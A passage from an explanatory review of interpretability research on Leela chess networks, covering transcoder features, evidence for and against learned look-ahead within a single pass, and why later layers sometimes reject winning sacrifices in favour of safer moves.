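| First choice leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | 0.3 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network processes candidate moves in parallel, using largely separate features for each. They also found that features for one move affect each other much more than they affect features for another move. In positions with a clear first choice, removing one feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, and later features for the other move by 1.8%.

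The overlap measure may exaggerate the separation. Move probabilities add up to one, so a feature that raises the probability of one leading move often lowers that of the other. If the lists favour features that raise a move's probability, many features will appear in only one list for this reason alone. Noise would also reduce the overlap. Lin and colleagues prefer to study moves above 25% because the results for less likely moves are noisier, and when the first move leads by at least 80 percentage points, the second has a probability of at most 10%.

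The influential features gathered on the start and end squares of the chosen move. In 1,000 random positions, these two squares' share of the total effect rose through the network and was close to 100% by the last layer. An even spread over the board would give them about 3%.

The output design makes some of this unavoidable. As Monroe and colleagues explain for Chessformer, which has the same kind of policy head, the score for a move from square a to square b is

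score(a → b) = q(a) · k(b) / √d

where q(a) and k(b) are lists of d numbers computed from the final vectors of those two squares. After the last attention step, no information can pass between squares before the policy head. A feature in the last MLP can therefore change a move's score only if it is on that move's start or end square. (It can still change the move's probability from elsewhere by changing the scores of other moves.) Even a network with random weights would show this concentration at the end.

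But the design doesn't determine when the network starts gathering the information. A network could leave it on other squares until the last attention step, whereas BT4 collects it gradually over many layers. The design also partly explains the low overlap, because moves with different start and end squares must draw on different squares at the end. Measuring overlap separately in the early layers, where the design doesn't force this separation, would show how much of the separation the network learned.

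### Features from two other chess networks

Poupart found the contrastive features by training a sparse autoencoder on an older, convolutional Leela network. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, so it describes what a layer contains rather than what the layer computes. Poupart divided the autoencoder's 2,048 features into two groups. Training penalised the first group for differing between a good line and a bad one from the same position, and the second for being active in both. The second group should therefore capture the differences between the two lines.

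The division hardly worked. A probe for recognising good lines scored 0.566 with the second group and 0.537 with the first, which was supposed to contain nothing that distinguished good lines from other lines. The features reproduced the activations fairly well, with an r² of 0.81, but some were active mainly on one square, such as a1, and others only in one particular line of play. Poupart chose the interpretable examples by hand, so they don't show how common such features are.

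Monroe and colleagues avoided this selection problem in a preliminary study of Maia-3, their Chessformer network that predicts human moves. They trained a transcoder on two of the eight layers of an earlier version, then took the first 20 features from each layer. Their order is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample. Of the 38 descriptions given, six read "not interpretable" and one "not fully interpretable". Others describe a square where a knight can give check, or an enemy knight attacked by one bishop and defended by another.

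So most features in these two layers have a recognisable pattern, at least in the examples that activate them most. But Monroe and colleagues chose the layers partly because early tests suggested they were easy to interpret. They didn't measure precision or recall, or change the features to see whether the predicted moves changed. One description combines two unrelated patterns, a rook in the corner and a possible move by a centre pawn, which sparse features should separate.

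### What the replacement layers leave out

Each of BT4's replacement layers explains more than 60% of the variance in the output of the layer it imitates. The fit is worse for attention in the middle layers, where information about distant pieces may be passing between squares. In language models, He et al. found that Lorsa and sparse autoencoders tend to make similar errors, so both may miss the same kinds of computation.

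The features may also partly reflect how the transcoder happened to train. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders for language models and found that about half of the activity in late layers came from features that closely matched single neurons. They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In the largest, with about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other copy, and many of those corresponded to neurons. Lin and colleagues don't report a second training run for BT4, so a new transcoder might divide the same decision into different features. The measured effects of changing a feature would still hold, but the feature might not be a natural unit of the network's computation.

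All the pathways come from this one network, although Lin and colleagues expect the method to work on any transformer. Interpreting the features is slow because the replacement layers contain about 490,000 of them, and language models still cannot label them reliably, even when given the position and the active squares.

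## Does the network look ahead within a single pass?

In one decision that Lin and colleagues traced, features for a later checkmating move influenced the network's choice of first move. Within a single pass, a network might choose a move for what it makes possible later, as chess players do, or it might only recognise a type of position in which that move usually works. There is good evidence that one Leela network uses information about specific future moves in some tactical positions. The evidence that it compares different lines of play is weaker, and nobody has yet described the procedure it follows.

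### Four ways to find a sacrifice

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which White wins by giving up a knight. The knight moves to g6 and checks the king on h8. Black must capture it with the pawn on h7, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

A network could arrive at the knight move in at least four ways:

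| Method | What the network would do here |
|---|---|
| Pattern lookup | Match the arrangement of pieces to earlier positions in which a knight check on g6 was good |
| Multi-move pattern | Also check conditions learned for this type of sacrifice, such as whether a rook can reach h4 |
| One future line | Represent the sequence of knight move, capture and rook move, and use its outcome to judge the knight move |
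| Search | Work out several sequences, evaluate where each one leads and choose the best |

The middle two are hard to tell apart because both need information about h4 before the rook gets there. They should differ in unfamiliar positions, because a multi-move pattern works only for combinations that resemble those in the training games, while a general method of following moves should also work for new ones.

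Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search in a blog post about the research, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). A network might follow one promising line and, if it fails, play a safe move without working out where that move leads. Jenner calls this look-ahead and uses "search" only for comparing several lines. The paper claims evidence only of look-ahead.

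### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

A network may not need to look ahead when the best move is obvious, so Jenner and colleagues selected positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known principal variation (the best moves for both sides) of at least three plies. They then compared two Leela networks on these puzzles, a 15-layer transformer with 109 million weights and a much weaker convolutional network with 390,000.

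The researchers kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's own moves a probability of 10% or less, which removed puzzles that can be solved by recognizing simple patterns. The strong network had to give each of those moves at least 50%, so that the researchers knew which line to look for inside it. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that each puzzle had one obvious reply and therefore only one move to look for at the third ply. Only 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met all three conditions.

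The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of those that remained, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. Most of the effects Jenner and colleagues found are weaker in the other 17%, so their results describe sacrifices better than they describe chess in general. The results also cover only puzzles that the network solves, although Sandmann and colleagues have since applied the same methods to puzzles it gets wrong.

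### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching replaces some of the network's activations with those from a similar position, here a slightly altered version of the puzzle in which the best move no longer works. If this sharply lowers the probability of the best move, the replaced activations carried information needed to choose it.

The change to the position has to be subtle. Removing White's queen, for example, would change activations all over the board and reveal nothing about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes to each position by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the changes that cut the strong network's probability for the best move below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's. From these, they picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. Patching should then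 locate the information that the strong network uses and the weak one does not.

Leela's input normally includes the game's recent history, which would be hard to alter consistently. So the researchers trained the network a little further to play equally well without the history.

They patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the effect on the log-odds of the best move:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

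Here p is the move's probability, so a probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0. Log-odds make it easier to compare effects on moves that start with different probabilities.

In layer 10, patching the target square of the third ply lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than this one, the first ply's target square and the altered square. These largest effects averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses the largest of 61 effects, so the third ply's target square does stand out.

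In the knight sacrifice, the square where patching has the largest effect is h6, the altered square, in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers. The network's design explains why h6 and g6 matter. At the start, h6 is the only square whose activations differ between the two positions, and at the end, the policy head uses the activations on g6 to score the knight move. But the design gives h4 no special role in a knight move to g6.

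The target square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter. Another possibility is that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse.

### How the information reaches the first move

If information about h4 affects the choice of a move to g6, some part of the network has to carry that information to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. One head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third ply's target square to the first ply's.

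Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to below 18%. This is a large effect for one of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights the network computes for each position, though it was smaller in most puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero did much less, except when the first two plies had different target squares. In those puzzles, the other weights together mattered more than this one. The head is probably one of several ways the network looks ahead, and it seems to work mainly for sacrifices.

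Other heads have attention patterns that follow the legal moves of one type of piece. By inspecting examples, the researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Once the network represents a future rook move to h4, the rook heads could pass information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used puzzles that continue beyond the third ply. In the heads for the piece that moves on that ply, they blocked all information leaving its target square except to its starting square, so that the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect, so general damage to the network can't explain the result. These heads probably also do simpler work, such as detecting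 current threats, so they are not dedicated to look-ahead.

### Reading the third ply with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third ply from the network's activations. It takes the first ply's target square t as given and scores every square y as a possible target for the third ply:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t))

Here h(y) and h(t) are the activations on the two squares, and U and V are weight matrices that the researchers fit. The full version adds a constant. An attention head matches queries with keys in the same way. The researchers chose this form because of what they had found in L12H12.

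On puzzles kept out of training, the probe predicted the right square 92% of the time after layer 12. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights were right 15% of the time. Training the network therefore makes the third ply much easier for a probe to predict, although the 92% figure applies only to puzzles with one clear continuation that the network would itself play.

As with other probes, the result doesn't show that the network uses the information. Jenner told Filan, in the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoils the network's play, but that random changes can do similar damage. The team also hadn't managed to make the network choose a particular different move by adding such a direction. The case for look-ahead depends on combining the probe, which finds a specific future move in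 the activations, with the patching and blocking experiments, which show that the network's choice depends on that future move's target square.

Even among the filtered puzzles, some showed no effect. Jenner's best guess in the interview was that some look-ahead always happens but makes little difference when simpler patterns already determine the move. In the comments under the blog post, Jenner added that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

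### How far ahead does the network look?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the same network, but with longer lines. Many of the original puzzles continue to a fifth ply, and Cruz collected about 2,200 more with exactly seven plies, the last of which is the player's fourth move.

The effects depended strongly on which plies shared a target square. Cruz labelled each sequence by its target squares, so that AAC means that the first two plies land on one square and the third on another:

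| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching square C |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent moves to the square the player just moved to, then the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| ABC | All three plies land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | The player moves to the square of the opponent's reply | Weak |

The patterns' effects ranked in the same order for plies 1 to 3 and plies 3 to 5, but for plies 5 to 7 the first two patterns had about equal effects. Cruz concludes that the network uses similar mechanisms at different depths instead of learning separate rules for each. L12H12 fits this only roughly. It often carried information back from the fifth ply when the last three plies followed the first pattern, but some groups of puzzles were exceptions.

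L12H12 was specialised in other ways. Patching it lowered the log-odds by 0.73 in three-ply puzzles with the AAC pattern, the same as a fall in probability from 50% to about 33%. That was the largest effect of any head in any group of three-ply puzzles. When all three target squares were different, no head stood out. L12H12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, mattered more in other lines. A general method of following moves shouldn't need different heads for checkmates and other wins, so this difference fits multi-move patterns at least as well as look-ahead.

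The seventh ply appears to be near the limit. Patching its target square had a small effect, and a probe could read it only slightly better than from a network with random weights. These puzzles may understate the network's range, because Cruz required the strong network to favour only the first three plies of the correct line. In some puzzles, it may have represented a different seventh ply. A single pass also runs each layer only once, so a network that worked through a line one ply at a time would eventually run out of layers. (Go provides a harder test of range, since a ladder can run for dozens of plies.)

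Probes could also decode the opponent's moves at the second and fourth plies, even though patching their target squares had no clear effect. The fourth ply was harder to decode than the player's own move at the fifth. The network may therefore represent the opponent's replies less directly than the player's moves. In a search, this would be a serious weakness, because a line fails if the opponent can avoid it.

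### Does the network compare different lines?

To test whether the network looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz searched about 4 million Lichess puzzles for positions with two competing first moves and found 609 that qualified. The network had to assign at least 30% probability to each first move and at least 70% to the next two plies in each line. The puzzles also had to end without checkmate, and the first and third plies of the two lines had to land on four different squares.

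Patching the target square of the third ply in either of the two lines often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. Information about the future of both lines therefore seems to affect the network's choice in the same pass.

This doesn't show that the network compares the two lines, because anything that lowers the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's, even if the network scores them independently. L12H12 appeared to carry information within each line but not between them, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that rival moves have largely separate features. The effects were also smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and Cruz compared four groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

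Jenner described a more direct test to Filan, but the team tried it on only a few positions and never published it. Each position had two first moves that could start a similar checkmating sequence. Interfering with one move left the network's evaluation high, while interfering with both lowered it by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A search would produce this result, because one winning line is enough to win. But recognising the two winning patterns separately could also produce it, because a value output already close to 100% can't rise much when a second pattern appears.

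### A test with composed chess problems

In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, an online forum used by AI researchers and enthusiasts, tested the network's predictions instead of its activations. The premise was that if the network picks the first move of a checkmating sequence because it has found the mate, its value head should predict a win.

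The test used problems from the website of Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition. Composers place pieces in unusual ways and try to make the first move hard to guess, so familiar patterns should help less than in ordinary games. The analyst collected 193,704 problems, then removed those with non-standard rules and those whose solutions Stockfish did not confirm. In 1,895 of the remaining problems, White has only one winning move, and 1,274 of those 1,895 are forced mates in fewer than ten moves by White.

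The network chose the right first move in just over half of the problems, but three results suggest that it seldom calculated the win. It solved deeper mates more often than short ones, whereas people and search programs usually find deeper mates harder. In the mates it solved, its predicted chance of winning averaged about 40%, regardless of depth, compared with about 30% in those it missed. Even in problems it solved, the predicted chance fell to zero when White was too far behind in material, although White was winning in all of them.

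The first result is the least convincing. The analyst points out that composers of short problems may choose more surprising first moves because they have fewer later moves to make interesting. Mate in four also takes seven plies, about as far as Cruz could detect look-ahead, so the network could look ahead all the way to mate only in the shortest problems.

The low winning chances are harder to reconcile with look-ahead, because a network that had followed a line to checkmate should put its winning chances near 100%, not at 40%. The ten-point gap between solved and missed mates may not reflect look-ahead, since the two groups of problems could differ in other ways, such as material.

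Jenner replied that the network may have solved many of these problems by luck. A first move can look natural for reasons unrelated to the mate, so the network may choose it without detecting why it wins. The low winning chances would then mean only that the problems were too hard for the network. Jenner and colleagues had tried to avoid such cases by removing puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. On the puzzles they kept, the value head did respond to the future move. For example, removing L12H12 lowered the log-odds of a win by 0.49.

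The analyst had also considered filtering with a weaker network, but expected the opposite complaint, that this would select problems this type of network is bad at. Both objections are reasonable, because one filter favours positions where look-ahead is likely to appear, and the composed problems may be too hard for it to appear even if the network uses it elsewhere.

Jenner and the analyst disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. Jenner finds it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expects most of the network's weights to store knowledge and patterns. The analyst accepts that the results would also fit a network that relies mostly on patterns, with look-ahead occasionally helping. But the analyst rules out a substantial contribution from deliberate calculation, and Jenner thinks the problems are too unusual to support that conclusion.

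### Could multi-move patterns explain the patching results?

The analyst had already raised a different objection in the comments under Jenner's blog post. A network that relied on patterns would still have to learn when the knight sacrifice fails. It fails, for example, if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. The network would therefore need information about h4, and disturbing that information would make the network less likely to choose the sacrifice. Patching would give the same result whether the network looked ahead or recognised the pattern.

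This criticism of the patching experiment is fair, because the altered positions differ from the originals in exactly the sort of detail that a multi-move pattern would have to include. In the example, the altered square h6 lies between the rook's target square and Black's king. Still, the experiment is evidence against a simple lookup that ignores future moves, at least in these puzzles.

Jenner sees no sharp boundary between patterns and look-ahead. From most specific to most general, a network could learn the sacrifice for these exact squares, for the mirror image as well, or for any capture on g6 where the h-pawn cannot safely recapture. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle of this range. Two findings support this view. The same attention heads work across many different positions, and Cruz found that similar patterns of target squares matter at different depths.

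The analyst replied that reusable parts are not enough. A network may have a general way to compute where a bishop can move, but if no training game showed a bishop blocking this type of mate, it might never use that computation to find the block. A network that followed the line would reach the rook's check, find the bishop's reply and reject the sacrifice.

Cruz wanted positions in which the network's top two first moves both lead to mate on the third ply. None of the 4 million Lichess puzzles had this pattern, so Cruz composed some by hand. Although some of these were fairly simple, the network did not always choose a mate, and in one position it chose neither of the two. L12H12 still attended to the squares involved, but weakly. A general look-ahead method should easily find a short mate of an unfamiliar type, so these failures suggest that the network depends on patterns from training,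 though there are too few of them to settle the matter.

### What would separate the explanations?

Researchers have described planning in much more detail in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. These networks run the same layers repeatedly before each move, so researchers can watch a plan develop. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read planned routes from the activations, and the routes became more accurate when the network had extra time. Adding the probes' directions to the last layer's activations made the network push a box along a longer route in 81% of tests, against 4% for random directions. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the planning procedure to the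 weights of a similar network. That network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, erases routes that run into obstacles, and lets competing routes suppress each other until one remains. Nobody has achieved this level of detail in chess, where an opponent can interfere and a piece may cross the whole board in one move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found no correlation between the network's thinking time and the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. The problems that are hard for a network that plans may therefore differ from those that are hard for a search program, which is a reason for caution about the composed problems.

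Controlling the training data would be one way to distinguish multi-move patterns from general look-ahead in chess. In a comment on Jenner's post, the analyst proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. Researchers would remove all examples of one tactical idea from the mate-prediction data but leave them in the move data, so the network would still learn to play the combination. If it could look ahead, it should also be able to follow its own moves to the end and predict the mate.

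Jenner expected the network to pass this test for a narrow idea, and thought it might also pass for a broad one, such as all mates along the back row. But a pass would not prove look-ahead, because if both predictions use the same layers, the mate predictor could reuse a pattern the network had learned for choosing moves. A clear failure would be more informative because it would show that the network cannot connect moves it already plays with the result they lead to.

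The analyst also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which the two sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead method should transfer to these better than patterns learned from competitive games. Jenner agreed that Leela would probably learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but expected most of the advantage to come from something closer to pattern recognition, so the speed of learning alone would not settle the disagreement.

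Steering the network, as in Sokoban, would need no new training. In a position with two combinations that have different first moves and different third plies, researchers could strengthen the network's representation of one third ply and check whether the network then prefers the first move that prepares it. Existing experiments mostly make the right move less likely, which could also happen if the change merely broke a pattern. A switch to the matching first move would be much better evidence that the network uses the future move to choose the present one, especially if the switch also happened in unfamiliar combinations.

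Researchers would need positions in which the opponent has a real choice to tell whether the network searches or represents only a single line, and the original filter removed most of these. A player needs only one winning continuation, but the first move has to work against every reply. If the network searches, blocking one of the player's two winning continuations should barely change its evaluation. But if the opponent has two good replies and the player has only one answer to each, blocking either answer should make the first move look bad. A network that represents only the most likely line would respond only if the blocked answer were part of that line.

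## Why does the network sometimes find the right move and then reject it?

A single pass through the network must combine tactical information with general habits of good play, and the two can favour different moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, read a provisional move from every layer of a Leela network. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first partway through the network but not at the end. The paper's later revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, argues that a preference for safe play in the last layers overrides correct tactical solutions. There is good evidence that this preference contributes, but nobody has worked out how the network implements it.

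### Reading a move from an unfinished calculation

The method adapts the logit lens, which researchers developed for language models. The logit lens applies the network's final output stage to the running total from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers had added nothing. This is possible because the running total has the same format after every layer.

Leela's network complicates this because it rescales the total after every addition:

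h ← Norm(α · h + f(h))

Here h is the running total for a square, f(h) is the output of an attention step or MLP, and α is a constant. Norm brings the numbers to a standard scale and then applies learned adjustments. Going straight from layer 8 to the policy head would skip the later rescaling, so Sandmann and colleagues kept the rescaling and set f(h) to zero in every later layer. They also removed the constants that Norm adds in those layers, though keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

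The policy head learned to read only the final layer's output, so it may misread the output of earlier layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gives implausible results for some language models, and that layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a translation for each layer. Sandmann and colleagues chose not to use it because the translations learn to reproduce the network's final output, which would hide the disagreements they wanted to study. That choice is sensible, but it means a poor reading from a middle layer does not show that the layer lacks the information.

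### The last three layers add most of the strength

To measure how good the readings are, Sandmann and colleagues entered them in a tournament as separate players. Each player chose its most probable move without search and played 400 games against every other player. (Layers run from 0 to 14.)

| Move read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
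| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The last three layers account for 60% of the gain in playing strength from input to output. The final layer alone adds about 600 Elo points, so the full network should score about 97% against the version that stops one layer earlier.

Some of the improvement in late layers may come from moving information to where the policy head can use it, rather than from new evaluations. Jenner and colleagues found that an attention head in layer 12 moves information about a future move to the first move's target square. The policy head cannot use that information to score the first move until it arrives there.

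Each layer could in principle keep the previous layer's ranking of the moves and just become more certain about it. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. They compared each layer's ranking with the final one using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If one layer ranks three moves A, B, C and the final ranking is B, A, C, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so Kendall's τ is 1/3. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings −1. In Leela, the median τ was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, then rose sharply. Leaving out moves that never reached the top five gave nearly the same result, so reordering among those moves doesn't explain the low scores. The spread of probability over the moves changed little with depth, which is also evidence against gradual sharpening.

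The network's top-ranked move can change repeatedly from layer to layer even when it ends up with the right answer. In one puzzle, Black wins with a knight sacrifice on g3. The sacrifice first led after layer 6, with a probability of 27%. A queen check that loses the queen overtook it in layers 9 and 10, and a rook move led after layer 12. The sacrifice then rose to 49% after layer 13 and finished at 88%.

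In the GPT-2 language models, τ rises almost steadily from layer to layer. The difference may have little to do with chess, because the GPT-2 models rescale their totals differently and choose from a whole vocabulary instead of a few dozen legal moves.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the winning first move is the top choice after some earlier layer but not at the end. In one example, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen:

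| Move | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% |

The three moves that overtake the queen capture are all quiet, and all of them lose.

The researchers searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles for similar cases, using filters like those in the original look-ahead experiments. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, so that it could finish the combination after the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. For comparison, they collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solves.

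In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, so the player's material drops below its starting level at some point in the line. The solution's first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks of different sizes, but the experiments on their cause used only one network.

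The winning move can rank first after an early layer even if the network hasn't detected why it wins. After layer 0 in the example above, four queen captures shared 98% of the probability, and the winning one had 46%. That layer seems to favour captures in general, so its top choice is weak evidence that it detected the mate. The reading after layer 12 is much stronger evidence, because by then the other three captures had fallen to about 6% combined. The winning move was still on top after layer 13 in only 44% of the forgotten puzzles. In the rest, it had led only in earlier layers, where it is more likely to rank first by chance.

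To find out whether the network had found the right moves by more than luck, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third ply's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. The effect met this threshold in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test. Probes predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

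They then tested whether the early choice depended on this information. They used puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the winning move ranked first after layer 13. In two attention heads, they cut the link from the third ply's target square to the first ply's. The winning move lost first place in 44.4% of these puzzles, compared with 7.5% when they instead cut each head's strongest other link. The information can also travel by other routes, so the early choice may depend on it in a larger share of puzzles.

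Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead works normally in forgotten puzzles and that something else overrides its result. Their experiments support this for a substantial share of these puzzles, but not all of them. Like the original experiments, they also can't distinguish look-ahead from a learned multi-move pattern. In either case, it remains unexplained why the network drops the move.

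### The value network recognises the win one ply later

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value network gives the higher value to the position after the winning move. The two networks' outputs are about different positions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The policy network selects a move before any move is played, while the value network evaluates the position after the program has played the move, which takes another pass.

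The two outputs agree at the puzzle position, before the winning move. The value network gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. After the winning move, the average in forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In the queen example, the winning chance rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

The low value before the move is consistent with how the network would play. If V(s → m) is the value after move m and π(m) is the policy probability of that move, the expected value is

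V̂(s) = Σ π(m) · V(s → m)

For example, if the policy network plays a winning move 10% of the time and a losing move 90% of the time, its winning chance is 10%. This calculation gives an average winning chance of 23.0% on the forgotten puzzles, close to the 21.6% that the value network predicts directly. The value network learned from the results of games the program played, so it should give a low value to positions where the policy network tends to miss the win.

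A program that searched one ply ahead and played the move with the best value would find most of these wins. This may be one reason Leela's networks play better when the program chooses moves by value rather than by policy.

### A late shift towards safety

Most of the rejected moves are risky in appearance, so Sandmann and colleagues measured whether later layers prefer safer moves. They used concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and threats. For each concept c, a layer's preference is the average change in c that its move probabilities would produce:

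Δc(ℓ) = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m read after layer ℓ, s is the current position and s′ is the position after the move. Suppose a quiet move raises the player's king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 30. If a layer gives the quiet move 40% and the sacrifice 60%, its preference is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 30 = −10. With 90% and 10%, the preference is +15.

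This measure shows which kinds of moves a layer favours, which a probe does not. On 10,000 positions from engine games, early and middle layers favoured moves that make threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the network increasingly favoured moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The shift alone doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles, because the network also gets much stronger over the same layers, and stronger play may be safer on average. Stockfish's terms describe only the position right after the move, so a queen sacrifice that forces mate on the next move can score badly for safety.

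### Steering the network away from safety

Sandmann and colleagues tested the cause by changing the network's activations. For each concept and layer, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases the full network's preference for the concept. They averaged the gradient over positions from engine games, then added a multiple of that average to the activations at every square. The strength of the change, α, is relative to the average length of the layer's activations, and a negative α weakens the preference.

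They tried this on the 10,000 chess puzzles used by Ruoss and colleagues. They chose the strength on a random half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits, to avoid picking a setting that only suited the test puzzles. At layer 13, putting less weight on reducing the opponent's threats worked best. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, far more than random directions did.

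With α fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 extra puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separately collected forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose α.

Steering also worked from layer 2, where increasing the preference for exposing the opponent's king brought the solve rate to 92.1%, with 186 losses. In the forgotten puzzles recovered this way, the winning move's probability hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log-odds came in the final layer. The early change apparently made the final layer less likely to lower the winning move's probability. This is some of the best evidence that an override happens in the final layer.

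These results show that the steered directions affect whether the network plays the winning move, but it is less certain that they represent safety. Nearly all the solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a change that made the network favor such moves would let it solve many puzzles even if the change had nothing to do with risk.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each of 31 concepts separates forcing moves from other moves. Concepts that separated them better also tended to steer better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 on two measures of success. But three of the four safety concepts steered better than this relationship predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical error for other concepts. The fourth, the player's own king safety, steered only slightly better than predicted. A bias toward forcing moves therefore explains part of the effect, and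 sensitivity to threats probably explains some of the rest.

Steering also solves some puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer. On the general puzzle set, it solved 34.4% of these and 62.4% of forgotten puzzles. These percentages imply about 700 puzzles that no layer had solved and 450 forgotten ones, so nearly half of the 519 gains were on puzzles that no layer had solved. They also suggest that forgetting accounts for about two fifths of the network's failures on this set.

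The gains are all in puzzles, where a winning move always exists and usually looks dangerous. In ordinary games, many sacrifices fail, and a network that gave less weight to threats might play worse. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the computation behind the preference, so the heads or neurons that cause the override remain unknown.

### Training favours the move that the network rejects

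Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training had taught the network to reject these moves. The policy learned to match search results, so if the search also missed the sacrifices, the final layer would be rejecting them as trained. The team ran the self-play search with its original training settings on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the winning move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

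So if these positions had appeared in training, the network would have been pushed towards the right answer. In 77.5% of them, the policy read after layer 13 was closer to the training target than the final policy was. The average cross-entropy, the policy part of the training loss, shows the trade-off:

| Puzzles | After layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 1.72 | 2.22 |
| Solved | 1.03 | 0.52 |

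The final layer increases the loss on forgotten puzzles but halves it on solved ones. Averaged over both sets, it lowers the loss from 1.21 to 0.98. Training adjusts the same weights for every position, so it can preserve a tendency that usually helps even if it is wrong in some rare positions. This plausibly explains why the final layer overrides the right move, but the experiment shows only that the target was right, not how the tendency developed.

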